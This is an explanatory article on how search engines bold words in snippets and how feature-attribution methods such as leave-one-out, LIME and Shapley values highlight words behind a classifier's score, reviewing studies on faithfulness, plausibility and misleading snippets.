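# Text highlighting and feature attribution as explanations of search results and text classifications

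## What highlighted text is taken to explain

Text highlighting uses bold type, a coloured background or shading to make some words in a text stand out. Web search engines bold the search words in the short extract, or snippet, under each result. Explanation tools for machine-learning models colour the words of a text by how much each one contributed to the model's output. Both present the marked words as an explanation of a result, such as why a page turned up in a search or why a program labelled a message as abusive.

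A query is the text a person types into a search box. A document is anything the search engine can return, such as a web page, a patent or a product description. The ranker is the model that scores how well each document fits the query, and the engine lists the documents from the highest score down. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the query "can you do yoga from a chair", for which the top five documents score 9.37, 9.34, 9.31, 9.31 and 9.29. These numbers mean little to anyone who doesn't know the formula behind them. Search engines used to show scores, or small bars, beside their results. *Presentation of Search Results* (Hearst, 2009) gives several reasons why they stopped, including that the top scores tend to be close together and that searchers often learn more from seeing the query words in context.

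A classifier assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review. Like a ranker, it works with scores, usually one for each label, and it assigns the label with the highest score. Current rankers and classifiers read text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Feature attribution takes a single score and divides the credit for it among the tokens. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) frames the user's question as which features mattered and by how much, and the method gives one number per feature. The simplest way to get such a number is to delete a word and measure how far the score falls. A heatmap then shows the numbers as stronger or weaker colour over the words.

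### Three claims behind one kind of mark

Suppose somebody searches for "how long does cooked rice last in the freezer" and the engine returns a page with four sentences on the subject. The passage and the ranker are invented. A designer could highlight the passage in at least three ways.

| What the mark means | The passage with its highlights |
|---|---|
| Match: "your words occur here" | **Cooked rice** spoils quickly at room temperature. Cool it within an hour and divide it between sealed bags. Frozen this way, it keeps for six months. Write the date on each bag before it goes in the **freezer**. |
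| Evidence: "this passage supports the answer" | Cooked rice spoils quickly at room temperature. Cool it within an hour and divide it between sealed bags. **Frozen this way, it keeps for six months.** Write the date on each bag before it goes in the freezer. |
| Attribution: "these words moved the model's score" | Cooked **rice** **spoils** quickly at room temperature. Cool it within an hour and divide it between sealed **bags**. Frozen this way, it keeps for six months. Write the date on each bag before it goes in the freezer. |

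Only "rice" has more than one kind of mark. The sentence that answers the question contains none of the words the match highlight marks, and the imagined ranker's score came from words that don't answer the question.

The three claims also require different checks. Anyone can confirm a match by comparing the two pieces of text. To check evidence, the reader has to understand the sentence and judge whether it supports the answer. An attribution is a claim about the model, so reading the page cannot confirm it. The words "spoils" and "bags" could have caused the page's score even if they are poor reasons for showing it.

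Rankers differ in how much the words that affect a document's score overlap with the words that match the query. Anand and colleagues describe an experiment in which Qiao and co-workers removed single words from documents and recorded how the scores changed in a ranker built on Google's language model BERT. Only a few words in each document mattered. Removing them often lowered the score sharply, and many were query words or close to them in meaning. For that ranker, bold query words would have been a fair first guess at an attribution. For another neural ranker, which compares short runs of words loosely, the most important words were only weakly related to the query.

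Highlights with different meanings look much alike. Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Say Again?*, list together the query terms that search engines highlight in titles and snippets, the answer passages highlighted in Google's featured snippets (extracts presented as direct answers), and the colours that show which words drove a classifier's prediction. A bold or tinted word seldom has a caption explaining what it marks, so readers have to infer the meaning.

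Readers sometimes take highlighted text to explain both the document and the program's reasoning. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people two kinds of explanation for a program that detects fake product reviews: coloured words, and written reasons from a language model. In their comments, participants often read an explanation both ways. One thought it showed whether the review was good. Another asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". This was a hard test for coloured words, because genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, but the request would apply to almost any heatmap.

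Knowing that a mark concerns the model does not end the ambiguity either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, draw up eight claims that a highlight might convey about a model's decision, six of which a viewer could reasonably believe. They sort these six into two overlapping readings. A viewer may take the marked words as a summary: the model picked out the important parts before deciding, and they hold everything that informed the decision. Or the viewer may take them as support for a decision that the model had already reached, perhaps on the basis of other words as well. (This is evidence for the model's decision, not evidence for an answer as in the table.)

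The difference matters when someone disputes the result. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine two models that both classify a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One highlights only the word "nice", while the other highlights enough of the review to serve as a summary. A reader who sees only "nice" highlighted can't tell whether the product's sturdiness affected the classification, because the model may have used words it didn't highlight. The longer highlight seems to let the reader tell, but only if the summary reading is correct.

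### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers judge explanations of models by two standards that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on language-processing software, argues that researchers should state which of the two they are testing and never substitute one for the other, because an explanation can have either without the other.

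*Aligning Faithful Interpretations* gives an example of a highlight that is plausible but not faithful. A reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The model that labels the review has two components: a selector that chooses the words to highlight, and a predictor that receives only those words. Suppose that "Iran" is a more reliable sign of a negative review than "disappointed", and that the selector has learned to imitate the highlights people make. The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", but passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which then returns "negative". The error looks like an understandable misreading of a mixed review. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have turned the label positive, but nothing on the screen would lead a reader to suspect this.

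Researchers had commonly accepted highlights from such models as faithful because the predictor provably saw only the highlighted words. That is also true here, but it concerns only the second half of the model, and the decision was made in the first half, which chose the words.

Conversely, a selector of the same type could learn to pass on commas for one label and full stops for the other. The highlighted commas would then be exactly what the predictor used, but any reader would take them for a malfunction. To look for signs of such codes in real systems, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a model's decision from the positions of the highlights, without the words. On film reviews with two possible labels, where chance gives 50%, the guesses were right 69% of the time for one model and 54% for another. This shows that the pattern of highlights carried information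 about the label, though it does not prove that the predictors relied on it.

Readers cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. They need the explanation because they don't know how the model reached its decision, so they can only compare the highlighted words with those they would have marked themselves, which tests plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes to be the program's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome in this case because it has legal consequences.

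Better performance by people who see the highlights also doesn't show that the highlights are correct. The same paper describes a fictional heatmap that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking displays, and their decisions would improve, even though all the highlights were false. Whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal is therefore a separate property, which Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls utility and treats alongside the other two.

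Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of what a large model computed, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some input. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which kinds of text.

### Justifying a result and explaining the system

The question "Why this result?" can be about the result or about the system that produced it. A film service, for example, can tell a customer that a film is a good choice because she liked others by the same director, or it can tell her that the program searches her viewing history for patterns, including a preference for certain directors. Schott and colleagues, who take the distinction from earlier work by Vig and co-workers, call the first explanation justification and the second system transparency, which here means an account of how the recommendation came about.

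A justification does not have to follow the program's steps. *Justification vs. Transparency* (2023), a study of a system that recommends scientific papers, defines a justification as conveying a conceptual model that may differ from the underlying algorithm. For example, the director may be a good reason to watch a film even if the program recommended it without using data about directors.

Match and evidence highlights mostly justify a result rather than explain how the system produced it. In the rice example, the sentence about six months is a sound reason to open the page, even if the ranker's score depended on "spoils". Calling that highlight unfaithful would judge it as an account of the score, which it doesn't have to be. It becomes misleading when the searcher concludes that the engine used that sentence to find the page. Attribution highlights are meant to explain the system, but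 they do so only partially, because they cover a single score and not how the engine gathered its candidates. If an engine scored pages purely by counting query words, match highlights would both justify the result and explain it.

One way to remove the doubt is to explain the connection in words. Schott and colleagues built a shopping assistant that turns vague wishes for a laptop ("rather small") into search criteria. One version highlighted the matching attributes of the recommended laptop. Another added a sentence beside each attribute, repeating the customer's request and giving the range of values the assistant had searched for as a result. In a study with 135 people, perceived transparency rose significantly when they had both the sentences and the highlights. This measures people's impressions and doesn't test their understanding, but the sentences did state the rule the system had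 applied, which highlighting alone cannot do.

### Who reads highlights, and what they want

Searchers mostly want to know whether a page is worth opening. Hearst writes that highlighted query terms draw the eye to the parts of a text most likely to be relevant and show how close together the terms are, which is a strong sign of relevance. Sometimes the snippet makes the visit unnecessary. For a search on how to keep cheese from going mouldy, some extracts already contained suggestions next to the query words. Searchers' interest in how the engine works seems to depend on the task. *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations* (Schott et al., 2024) reports that participants saw no need for explanations when the answer was a single date or value, but found short ones useful for more complex searches, such as choosing a product.

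People who screen research papers for a systematic review, a survey of all the studies on a medical question, read many titles and abstracts and decide which papers to keep. They meet two of the three claims in this work. Harrison, Griffin and colleagues (2020), in *Software tools to support title and abstract screening for systematic reviews*, compared 15 screening programs and had seven medical researchers weigh the features. The researchers rated keyword highlighting "desirable", the middle grade of five, and automatic ranking or classification of papers one grade lower. Keyword highlighting marks matches, which helps the screener find a term. The screening system in *Accelerating Evidence Synthesis in Observational Studies* instead marks the words that contributed to its recommendation to include or exclude a paper. A screener who switched from one kind of program to the other could easily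 mistake these marks for keyword matches.

Content moderators need to know which part of a post breaks which rule. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 professional moderators at Snapchat judge posts with no explanation, with the text of the rule in question, or with tagged spans that identified, for instance, the group under attack and the dehumanising comparison. The rule text made no difference to their speed. The tagged spans saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, with no significant change in accuracy, and 84% of the moderators preferred them. These spans were evidence marks taken from an existing set of human annotations, because the best model available was wrong too often to supply them. The result therefore does not show how moderators would perform with a heatmap of a classifier's scores. The tags also named the reason for each mark,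 which plain colour does not do.

Attribution matters most to developers. When a model makes a mistake, they want to know whether it relied on the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, the two faults need different fixes. Developers also look for models that reach correct answers through a shortcut learned from the training data, which will fail on other data. A highlight that always marks sensible words does not help them find such shortcuts, although people who rely on the model for advice may well prefer it, and they tend to trust the model more when the marked words are the ones they would have chosen.

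## How search engines choose and mark snippets

Most people encounter match highlights in web search snippets. These snippets are usually query-biased, meaning that the engine chooses an extract based on the query's words, so the same page can appear with different extracts in different searches. Showing search words in context dates back to at least 1959, but Hearst recounts that early web engines showed only the first few sentences of a page because storage was expensive and keeping copies of whole pages raised intellectual property questions. Query-biased snippets became standard after Google began storing the full text of pages.

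In a 1998 experiment that Hearst describes, Tombros and Sanderson compared query-biased extracts with the opening sentences of each document. Their 20 participants picked out relevant documents more accurately with the query-biased extracts and opened the full text significantly less often. White and co-workers later found similar benefits for speed and satisfaction in a study of 24 people.

### From page to snippet

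The large search engines don't publish the details of their methods, but published systems follow similar steps. A system splits the page into passages, usually sentences or parts of sentences, and scores each one against the query. It then takes the highest-scoring passages, trims them to fit the space and marks the matching words.

According to Hearst, a passage's score typically depends on the proportion of the query words it contains, its position on the page and the other words in it. Goldstein and co-workers found that names were more common in sentences that make good summaries. Words that point back to an earlier sentence, such as "this" and "these", counted against a sentence, as did "not" and "no".

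This procedure can miss the answer on the invented page about rice. For the query "how long does cooked rice last in the freezer", a program that ignores small words such as "in" and "the" finds two query words in the opening sentence ("Cooked rice spoils quickly at room temperature"), one in the closing sentence, which mentions the freezer, and none in between. With room for two sentences, it would leave out the one that says the rice keeps for six months. A program that also accepts variants might count "frozen" as a match for "freezer". The sentence with the answer would then tie with the closing sentence, and a rule that prefers earlier sentences would put the answer in the snippet.

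When the query words lie far apart on a page, whole sentences take up too much of the screen, so many engines join fragments with ellipses. Rose, Orr and Kantamneni (2007), in *Summary Attributes and Perceived Search Quality*, tested the effect in surveys of about 2,500 Yahoo users each. Editors wrote several extracts for the same search that differed in only one respect. Choppy fragments made the text seem less readable and more cluttered. Cutting off part of a sentence also changed how much people trusted the page and how well they felt they understood why the engine had retrieved it, although the position of a cut has nothing to do with the ranking. Extracts that lost the end of a sentence did best, ahead of complete sentences.

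According to *Control your snippets in search results*, Google's guide for website owners, Google creates snippets automatically, mainly from the page content that "best relates to a user's specific search". It sometimes uses the meta description instead, a summary that the owner writes into the page's code. Goodwin (2024) reported that Google had corrected the guide because the earlier wording made meta descriptions and other machine-readable data look like the primary sources. Owners can also forbid snippets, limit their length or exclude parts of a page, so Google may not be allowed to show the passage that best fits a query. Some searches may not produce snippets at all, since, according to Pew Research Center's *Google announces changes to Search* (2026), queries will sometimes open an interactive AI experience instead of a list of links.

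The guide gives no rule for bold type, and engines mark more than exact matches. Mi and Jiang (2019), in *Understanding the Interpretability of Search Result Summaries*, noted that some of the words Bing marked in its results did not occur in the query. Zhang (2018), in *Beyond Query-Oriented Highlighting*, shows an engine marking "support" for the query "eBay customer service number". In featured snippets, Google may bold a possible answer. For "roselle for hypertension", it bolded a phrase about a fall in blood pressure, which marks evidence where searchers are used to seeing matches. In advertisements, marked text may also be a link. Adegbola (2026), in *Google tests clickable hyperlinks in Search ad descriptions*, reports a trial in which Google turns selected phrases of the advertiser's text into links.

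### Bold words and the ranking

A search engine normally scores and ranks a large number of documents, then makes snippets only for the few it is about to show. The snippet program selects passages that fit the query without checking what caused the page's score, so it would mark the same words whether the page came first or ninth.

Some newer systems produce the snippet before ranking the page. Rankers built on large neural networks need a lot of computation to process long documents, so they typically take only a page's address, title and snippet as input (Kazai, Mitra and colleagues, 2022, *Less is Less*). The snippet then shows text the model used, but the bold words still don't show how the model weighed that text.

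Even when a ranker does nothing but match words, the marks are a poor guide to the score. The standard example is BM25, a formula that Robertson and co-workers developed in the 1990s. It scores a document *D* for a query *Q* like this:

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{q\in Q}\text{idf}(q)\cdot\frac{f(q,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

Here *f(q, D)* is the number of times the query word *q* occurs in the document, |*D*| is the document's length and *L* is the average document length in the collection. The constant *k*₁ controls how quickly the value of each repetition falls, and *b* controls the size of the penalty for long documents. The inverse document frequency, idf, is high for rare words. In a common version, it is roughly the natural logarithm of the number of documents in the collection divided by the number that contain the word. Under this version, a word with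 an idf of 6 occurs in about one document in 400, and a word with an idf of 1 occurs in more than a third of them.

The score is a sum with one term for each query word, so anyone with the formula can read off exactly what each word contributed. (Neural rankers allow no such reading, and "How words are scored for a ranking" describes the substitutes.) Suppose someone searches for "saxifrage garden" and finds a nursery's page with this snippet:

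> **Garden** tools, **garden** furniture and seeds, and a few **saxifrage** plants for the rock **garden**.

If the page is of average length, the two words occur only in these places, and *k*₁ is 1.2, the part of the formula in large brackets equals 1.

| Query word | idf | Bold marks | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| saxifrage | 6 | 1 | 6 × (1 × 2.2) / (1 + 1.2) = 6.0 |
| garden | 1 | 3 | 1 × (3 × 2.2) / (3 + 1.2) ≈ 1.57 |

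"Saxifrage" supplies 79% of the score and has one of the four marks. Repeating "garden" more often would hardly change that share. One occurrence contributes 1.0, two contribute 1.375 and three contribute 1.57, and the total stays below 2.2 however often the page repeats the word.

The formula gives the exact contribution of each word to the page's score, but not of each occurrence. It assigns 1.57 to "garden" and can't divide that among the word's three occurrences, even though the engine marks each one. Unmarked words also affect the score because they make the page longer. If the same page were twice the average length, with *b* at its usual value of 0.75, the contribution of "saxifrage" would drop from 6.0 to about 4.3, but the snippet could look exactly the same.

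Web engines also rank pages using information that isn't in their text. Links from other sites can raise a page's rank, and so can a recent date if the query is about news. The searcher's location or earlier searches may also change the order. Google says its ranking systems also use signs that a source is expert and trustworthy. Two pages with identical snippets can therefore rank far apart, and the bold type doesn't show why.

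Searchers nonetheless tend to feel that snippets explain the results. Mi and Jiang had 40 people, most of them undergraduates, carry out search tasks and then rate summaries, each made up of a title, an address and a snippet. One of the ratings was for whether they could understand why the engine had returned the result for their keywords, and 87% of the 1,252 summaries received one of the top two grades out of five. This figure may be somewhat too high, since results that participants had clicked made up 44% of the rated summaries but only 14% of all the results returned. Participants were also more likely to click on a result when they felt they understood why it was there, even after Mi and Jiang controlled for how useful participants expected the page to be.

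Mi and Jiang leave open whether this understanding was accurate. It could easily be wrong in the saxifrage example, where someone judging by the number of bold words would conclude that the page ranked for "garden".

### What marking does to speed, clicks and accuracy

Snippets with more query words do not reliably attract more clicks. Hearst summarises a study by Clarke and co-workers of 10,000 pairs of neighbouring results in which the lower one drew more clicks, even though people tend to choose results near the top. In some of these pairs, the lower result's summary matched every query word once, while the summary above it repeated some query words and lacked others. Rose and colleagues varied the number of query words in an extract from two to eight and found no effect on people's ratings, although they had expected extracts with many query words to look like spam. In Mi and Jiang's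 data, the number of query words in the snippet did not significantly predict clicks.

These findings concern the presence of the words. Measuring the effect of marking them requires keeping the text the same and changing only its appearance. Aula did this in a 2004 experiment, which Hearst also reports. Twenty-seven people searched lists of results for the one that answered a question, and they were significantly slower when the query words were bold than when the text was plain. The bold type may have drawn their eyes to words they already knew instead of the answer they were looking for. Aula cautioned against giving up bold type on this evidence alone, because finding one answer among wrong ones differs from judging whether a page is relevant.

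In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Snippet Visualizations to Improve Web Search* (2025), 37 people did complex search tasks using snippets with unmarked query words, with yellow backgrounds, or with shades that depended on how many query words stood next to each other. The researchers combined each style with no picture, one picture or several small pictures of the page. The shades made people significantly faster and more satisfied than plain text snippets did, but had no significant effect on how well people did the tasks.

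Highlighting can also help people choose between meanings of a word. Iofciu, Craswell and Shokouhi (2009), in *Evaluating the Impact of Snippet Highlighting in Search*, gave participants ten results for an ambiguous query and asked them to find pages about one meaning. The query word is little help in this task because it is likely to appear in results for every meaning. Highlighting other important words in the snippets shortened the time to a click under certain conditions, without making people worse at identifying relevant pages.

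Zhang wanted to know which words searchers would mark themselves, and the eBay query shows why that might matter. On both Google and Bing, eBay's own page ranked above a less trustworthy site, but the lower result had more marked words (11 versus 1 on one engine and 9 versus 3 on the other). One of the lower results advertised a free telephone number that eBay did not offer.

Ten experienced searchers marked between one and five useful words or phrases in every snippet for 24 queries. They often marked words that were not in the query. For example, all ten marked the date when the search was for the date of a person's death. Zhang then had 36 first-year students carry out the searches, half of them with Google's usual marking and half with one of three alternatives. The changes below are relative to Google's marking.

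| What the alternative marked | Time on the results page | Number of results clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three long phrases per snippet | −12.8% | −10.5% |
| Words that at least five annotators chose for a query, marked in all its results | −13.8% | −5.5% (not significant) |
| Words or phrases that at least four annotators chose in that snippet | −12.5% | −9.1% |

The last alternative marked about as much text as Google did, so its effect came from which words it marked, not how many. It reduced time by 27% on tasks where a snippet contained the answer and by 6% on the others. Answers in snippets also explain some of the lost clicks, because people who had already read the answer didn't need to open the page.

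The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because Zhang counted a difference as significant at the 10% level, where most researchers require 5%, and did not compare how often people found the right answer under each kind of marking. Deciding quickly from a marked phrase is an improvement only if the phrase is correct. Search engines would also have to find the useful words without human annotators. Zhang trained a program to do this and measured it with F1, a score that falls both when the program misses useful words and when it marks too many words. The program scored 78% for useful words that were in the query but only 37% for those that were not.

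### Snippets that mislead about their page

A snippet can match the query well and still misrepresent the page. Kazai and colleagues asked trained assessors to rate about 12,000 Bing results, first from the address, title and snippet, then again after seeing the page. Seeing the page helped them in 48% of cases. They changed their rating in 28% of cases, and slightly more than half of these changes were downward. When assessors lowered a rating but could not point to text on the page that explained the change, the usual reason was that the page lacked one of the query words. Bold type marks only the query words that are present, so readers have to notice the missing ones themselves.

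A searcher who misjudges a page's relevance from its snippet wastes a click. The harm is greater when she takes the snippet as the answer and never opens the page. In *The Impact of Snippet Reliability on Misinformation in Online Health Search*, Hashavit, Stern and colleagues (2024) measured how often this would mislead people about medical treatments. They chose seven treatments, such as acupuncture for epilepsy and ginkgo for tinnitus, for which reviews of the clinical trials had found no benefit or no clear answer. For each treatment they took six web pages that Google returned. Two annotators read every page and labelled its view of the treatment as effective, ineffective or inconclusive. Hashavit and colleagues dropped any page on which the annotators disagreed or whose title revealed its view.

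Paid online participants then saw the titles and snippets, without access to the pages, and judged what each page concluded. Some saw Google's snippets, others saw extracts that one of the annotators had picked by hand to summarise the page's view, and a third group saw snippets from a program that the researchers had built as an alternative. Each method had 42 snippets, and ten people judged each snippet, giving 420 judgments per method.

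| Source of the snippets | No view found | Different view from the page | Same view as the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 118 (28%) | 147 (35%) | 155 (37%) |
| The researchers' program | 83 (20%) | 85 (20%) | 252 (60%) |
| Human annotator | 38 (9%) | 52 (12%) | 330 (79%) |

(The paper's abstract gives 19.67% and 20.33% for the program's two kinds of failure, but the counts in its tables come to 19.76% and 20.24%.)

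Participants' errors with Google's snippets tended to favour the treatment. When they found a view in a snippet, they took it to say that the treatment worked in 59% of judgments for inconclusive pages and 36% for pages that called it ineffective. With the hand-picked extracts, the figures were 4% and 1%. Participants had little sense that Google's snippets left anything out. Afterwards, only 6 of the 70 who had seen them said they were not sure whether the treatment worked. Average confidence was 7 out of 10 with Google's snippets and 6.8 with the hand-picked extracts.

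Hashavit and colleagues blame the practice of choosing sentences that match the query words. For one page about acupuncture and asthma, Google's snippet explained what acupuncture is, although the page concluded that there was too little evidence to recommend it for asthma. The researchers used neutral queries such as "roselle for hypertension". Most people ask whether a treatment works, and the researchers expect that adding words such as "effective" would bring up even more favourable sentences, but they did not test this.

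Their own program picks the snippet by deletion, the simplest form of feature attribution. They trained a classifier on 2,837 medical abstracts to label a text's view of a treatment. To make a snippet, the program narrows the page down to the paragraphs most likely to state a conclusion and has the classifier label them. It then removes one sentence at a time. If *M*ᵥ(*d*) is the classifier's score for the chosen label *v* on the text *d*, the contribution of sentence *s* is

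$$C(s)=M_v(d)-M_v(d\ \text{without}\ s)$$

and the sentence with the largest contribution becomes the snippet. The result is an attribution that serves as evidence. It identifies the sentence that mattered most to a classifier of medical opinions, which is a separate model from the ranker, so it doesn't explain the page's rank any better than bold query words do.

The improvement was large but uneven. With pages that called a treatment effective, people failed to find a view in 13% of judgments, down from 37% with Google's snippets. With inconclusive pages, failures rose slightly, from 22% to 26%. The study covers only 42 pages, about treatments chosen because opinions on them differ, so its percentages aren't reliable estimates of error rates for health searches in general. The researchers had earlier found that pages about treatments that work almost all agree, so snippets are less likely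 to misrepresent them.

### Featured snippets

Featured snippets encourage people even more strongly to stop reading at the results page. The Outline's *Wrong Answer* dates the format to 2014. Google shows an extract from a page in a box, usually at the top of the results, with the link below the text instead of above it. In an older version of its help page, Google explained that featured snippets "come from web search listings", so the program chooses among pages the engine has already found for the query. The current version is vaguer, with Google picking snippets by how well they answer the question and how helpful they are.

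A featured snippet may accurately quote a bad page. In 2015, the question "What happened to the dinosaurs?" produced a sentence from a fundamentalist Christian site about the indoctrination of children. A snippet can also turn a good page into bad advice. In 2021, Google answered a search about seizures with a list of things to do, but it had taken the list from under a "do not" heading and left the heading out. Robertson, in the Verge article *Google search will stop telling you when Snoopy assassinated Abe Lincoln*, describes the result as "the precise opposite of good advice".

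Every line in that list was genuine text from a relevant page, so a match highlight would have been correct, and a check that the words occurred in the source would have passed. The error came from what the program had cut, and the reader could discover it only by opening the page. The roselle snippet failed in a similar way. Its bold phrase came from one trial covered in a review, but the review's overall finding was that the evidence was too uncertain to support any conclusion. Gizmodo's *Google Realizes It Needs to Do More to Fight Misinformation in Searches* describes a milder case. The query "can I remove a tick with my teeth?" returned official advice to "pull upward with steady, even pressure", but the snippet omitted that this referred to tweezers.

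Google announced two changes to featured snippets in August 2022. Its systems now check the short answer printed in larger type above some snippets against other pages that they rate as high quality. This should catch mistakes like one Google made earlier, when it answered a question about how long sunlight takes to reach Earth with a figure for Pluto. Google also says it now shows 40% fewer featured snippets for questions that assume something false, such as "When did Snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln?"

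Pandu Nayak, a vice-president for search at Google, acknowledged to reporters that neither change would have prevented the seizure snippet. Nayak thinks the solution is for the algorithms to "appropriately extract enough of the context". Google also removes featured snippets that break its rules, partly based on user reports. One of the rules forbids contradicting expert consensus on medical questions. The rules do not apply to the ordinary snippets further down the page, the kind that Hashavit and colleagues tested.

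## How words are scored for a classifier's prediction

An attribution highlight has to come from a model's score, whereas a search engine can choose the bold words in a snippet without using the model that ranked the page. Researchers have devised several ways to divide a model's score among the words. These methods can differ on the size of a word's contribution, and even on whether the word raised or lowered the score.

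Such a disagreement can arise over just two words. For example, a classifier might rate the tone of reviews, with positive scores for praise and negative scores for criticism, and a reviewer might write only "not bad".

| Text given to the classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| neither word | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "bad" | −0.8 |
| "not bad" | +0.4 |

The separate scores of "not" and "bad" add up to −1.0, but the phrase "not bad" scores +0.4, so the combination adds 1.4. An attribution has one number for each word and none for the combination. Every method therefore has to credit that 1.4 to "not", to "bad" or to both.

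### Deleting one word at a time

Leave-one-out scores a word by subtracting the score of the text without that word from the score of the full text, the same calculation that Hashavit and colleagues' snippet program applied to sentences. Removing "not" leaves "bad", and the score falls from +0.4 to −0.8, so "not" gets +1.2. Removing "bad" leaves "not", with a score of −0.2, so "bad" gets +0.6. Both words would be green on a heatmap that uses green for positive contributions. Their attributions add up to 1.8, more than four times the full text's score, because removing either word breaks up the phrase, so each word's attribution includes the full 1.4 that comes from combining them.

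Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used this approach on three neural networks that classified sentences from film reviews. They measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label, not of the label the network had chosen, so a negative attribution in their study marks a word whose removal made the correct label more probable. One example was "revelatory" in a sentence that annotators had labelled negative and that began "flat, but with a revelatory performance". The attributions also depended heavily on the network. The average attribution for "disaster", over the test sentences that contained it, was 3.7 in one network and 0.02 in another.

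Leave-one-out can miss important words when a text contains redundant words. Suppose a review contains both "excellent" and "superb", and either would be enough for the top score. Deleting either one leaves the score unchanged, so both words get zero importance. The method also assumes that deletion fairly represents a word's absence. A sentence with a missing word may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

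### Fitting a simple formula with LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It removes many words at once and looks for a simple formula that imitates the classifier on the shortened texts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make thousands of copies of the text, each missing a random set of words.
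2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the classifier's score from the words present in the copy. Each word's coefficient is its attribution.

In symbols, LIME chooses the coefficients *w* that minimise

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\Bigl(f(z)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

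Here *z* is a copy, *f(z)* is the classifier's score for it, and *z*ᵢ is 1 if the copy contains word *i* and 0 if it doesn't. *D* is the distance between the copy and the original text *x*, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME also limits the formula to a fixed number of words to keep the explanation short. Its basic form for text removes or keeps all occurrences of a word together, so a word that appears three times has a single attribution.

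"Not bad" has four possible copies, counting the full phrase and the empty text. If all four count equally, the best formula gives "not" +0.5 and "bad" −0.1. If the full phrase instead has a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.1, the attributions become +0.92 and +0.32. Changing only the weighting therefore changes the sign of "bad", and a reader of the heatmap is unlikely to know which weighting was used.

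A linear formula can't reproduce the combined effect of "not" and "bad" under any weighting. With equal weights, it predicts +0.05 for "not bad", but the classifier's score is +0.4. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits and reporting this to the user. Because the copies are sampled randomly, a second set can also give different attributions. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates several sources of uncertainty in LIME's results and warns against overlooking them.

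LIME can still reveal gross faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labeled 94% of held-out posts correctly. For one post, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

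### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its members. Each member's share is the amount they add when the members join one by one, averaged over every possible order. For a classifier, the members are words and the proceeds are the score.

| Order of adding the words | Effect of adding "not" | Effect of adding "bad" |
|---|---|---|
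| "not", then "bad" | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| "bad", then "not" | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.5 | −0.1 |

The Shapley values add up to the score, +0.4. Each word gets half of the 1.4 that the combination contributes, but that 0.7 does not offset the −0.8 that "bad" scores alone. A heatmap of Shapley values would therefore colour "bad" as negative, while leave-one-out colours it as positive for the same classifier and text.

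For a text with *n* words, the Shapley value of word *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\ \text{with}\ i)-v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum covers every set *S* of the other words, including the empty set. *v(S)* is the score when only the words in *S* are present, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the words in *S* come before word *i* in a random order.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave a reason to prefer Shapley values. They showed that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions from features, only Shapley values meet three requirements. The contributions, plus a starting value for when no features are known, must add up to the model's output. A feature missing from the input must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature's effect stays the same or grows in every combination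 with other features, its attribution must not fall.

The proof takes *v(S)* as given, so someone must first decide what it means for a word to be absent. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, uses the model's average output over possible values of the unknown features. In practice it often assumes that features are independent and fills the gaps with values from other examples, but words in a sentence are far from independent. Filling the gap in "not ___" with any word from other reviews could give "not Tuesday", whereas a program that accounts for context would choose words such as "good" or "great". If the model's output averaged −0.6 over the likely continuations, instead of the −0.2 in the table, the Shapley value of "bad" would change from −0.1 to +0.1.

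According to Sarpong and Commey's survey, the two ways of filling gaps give the same results only when the features are independent. They cite Sundararajan and Najmi, who found four definitions of the Shapley value for explaining models and showed that these definitions give different results even on simple examples. They recommend that anyone who publishes Shapley values state which definition they used.

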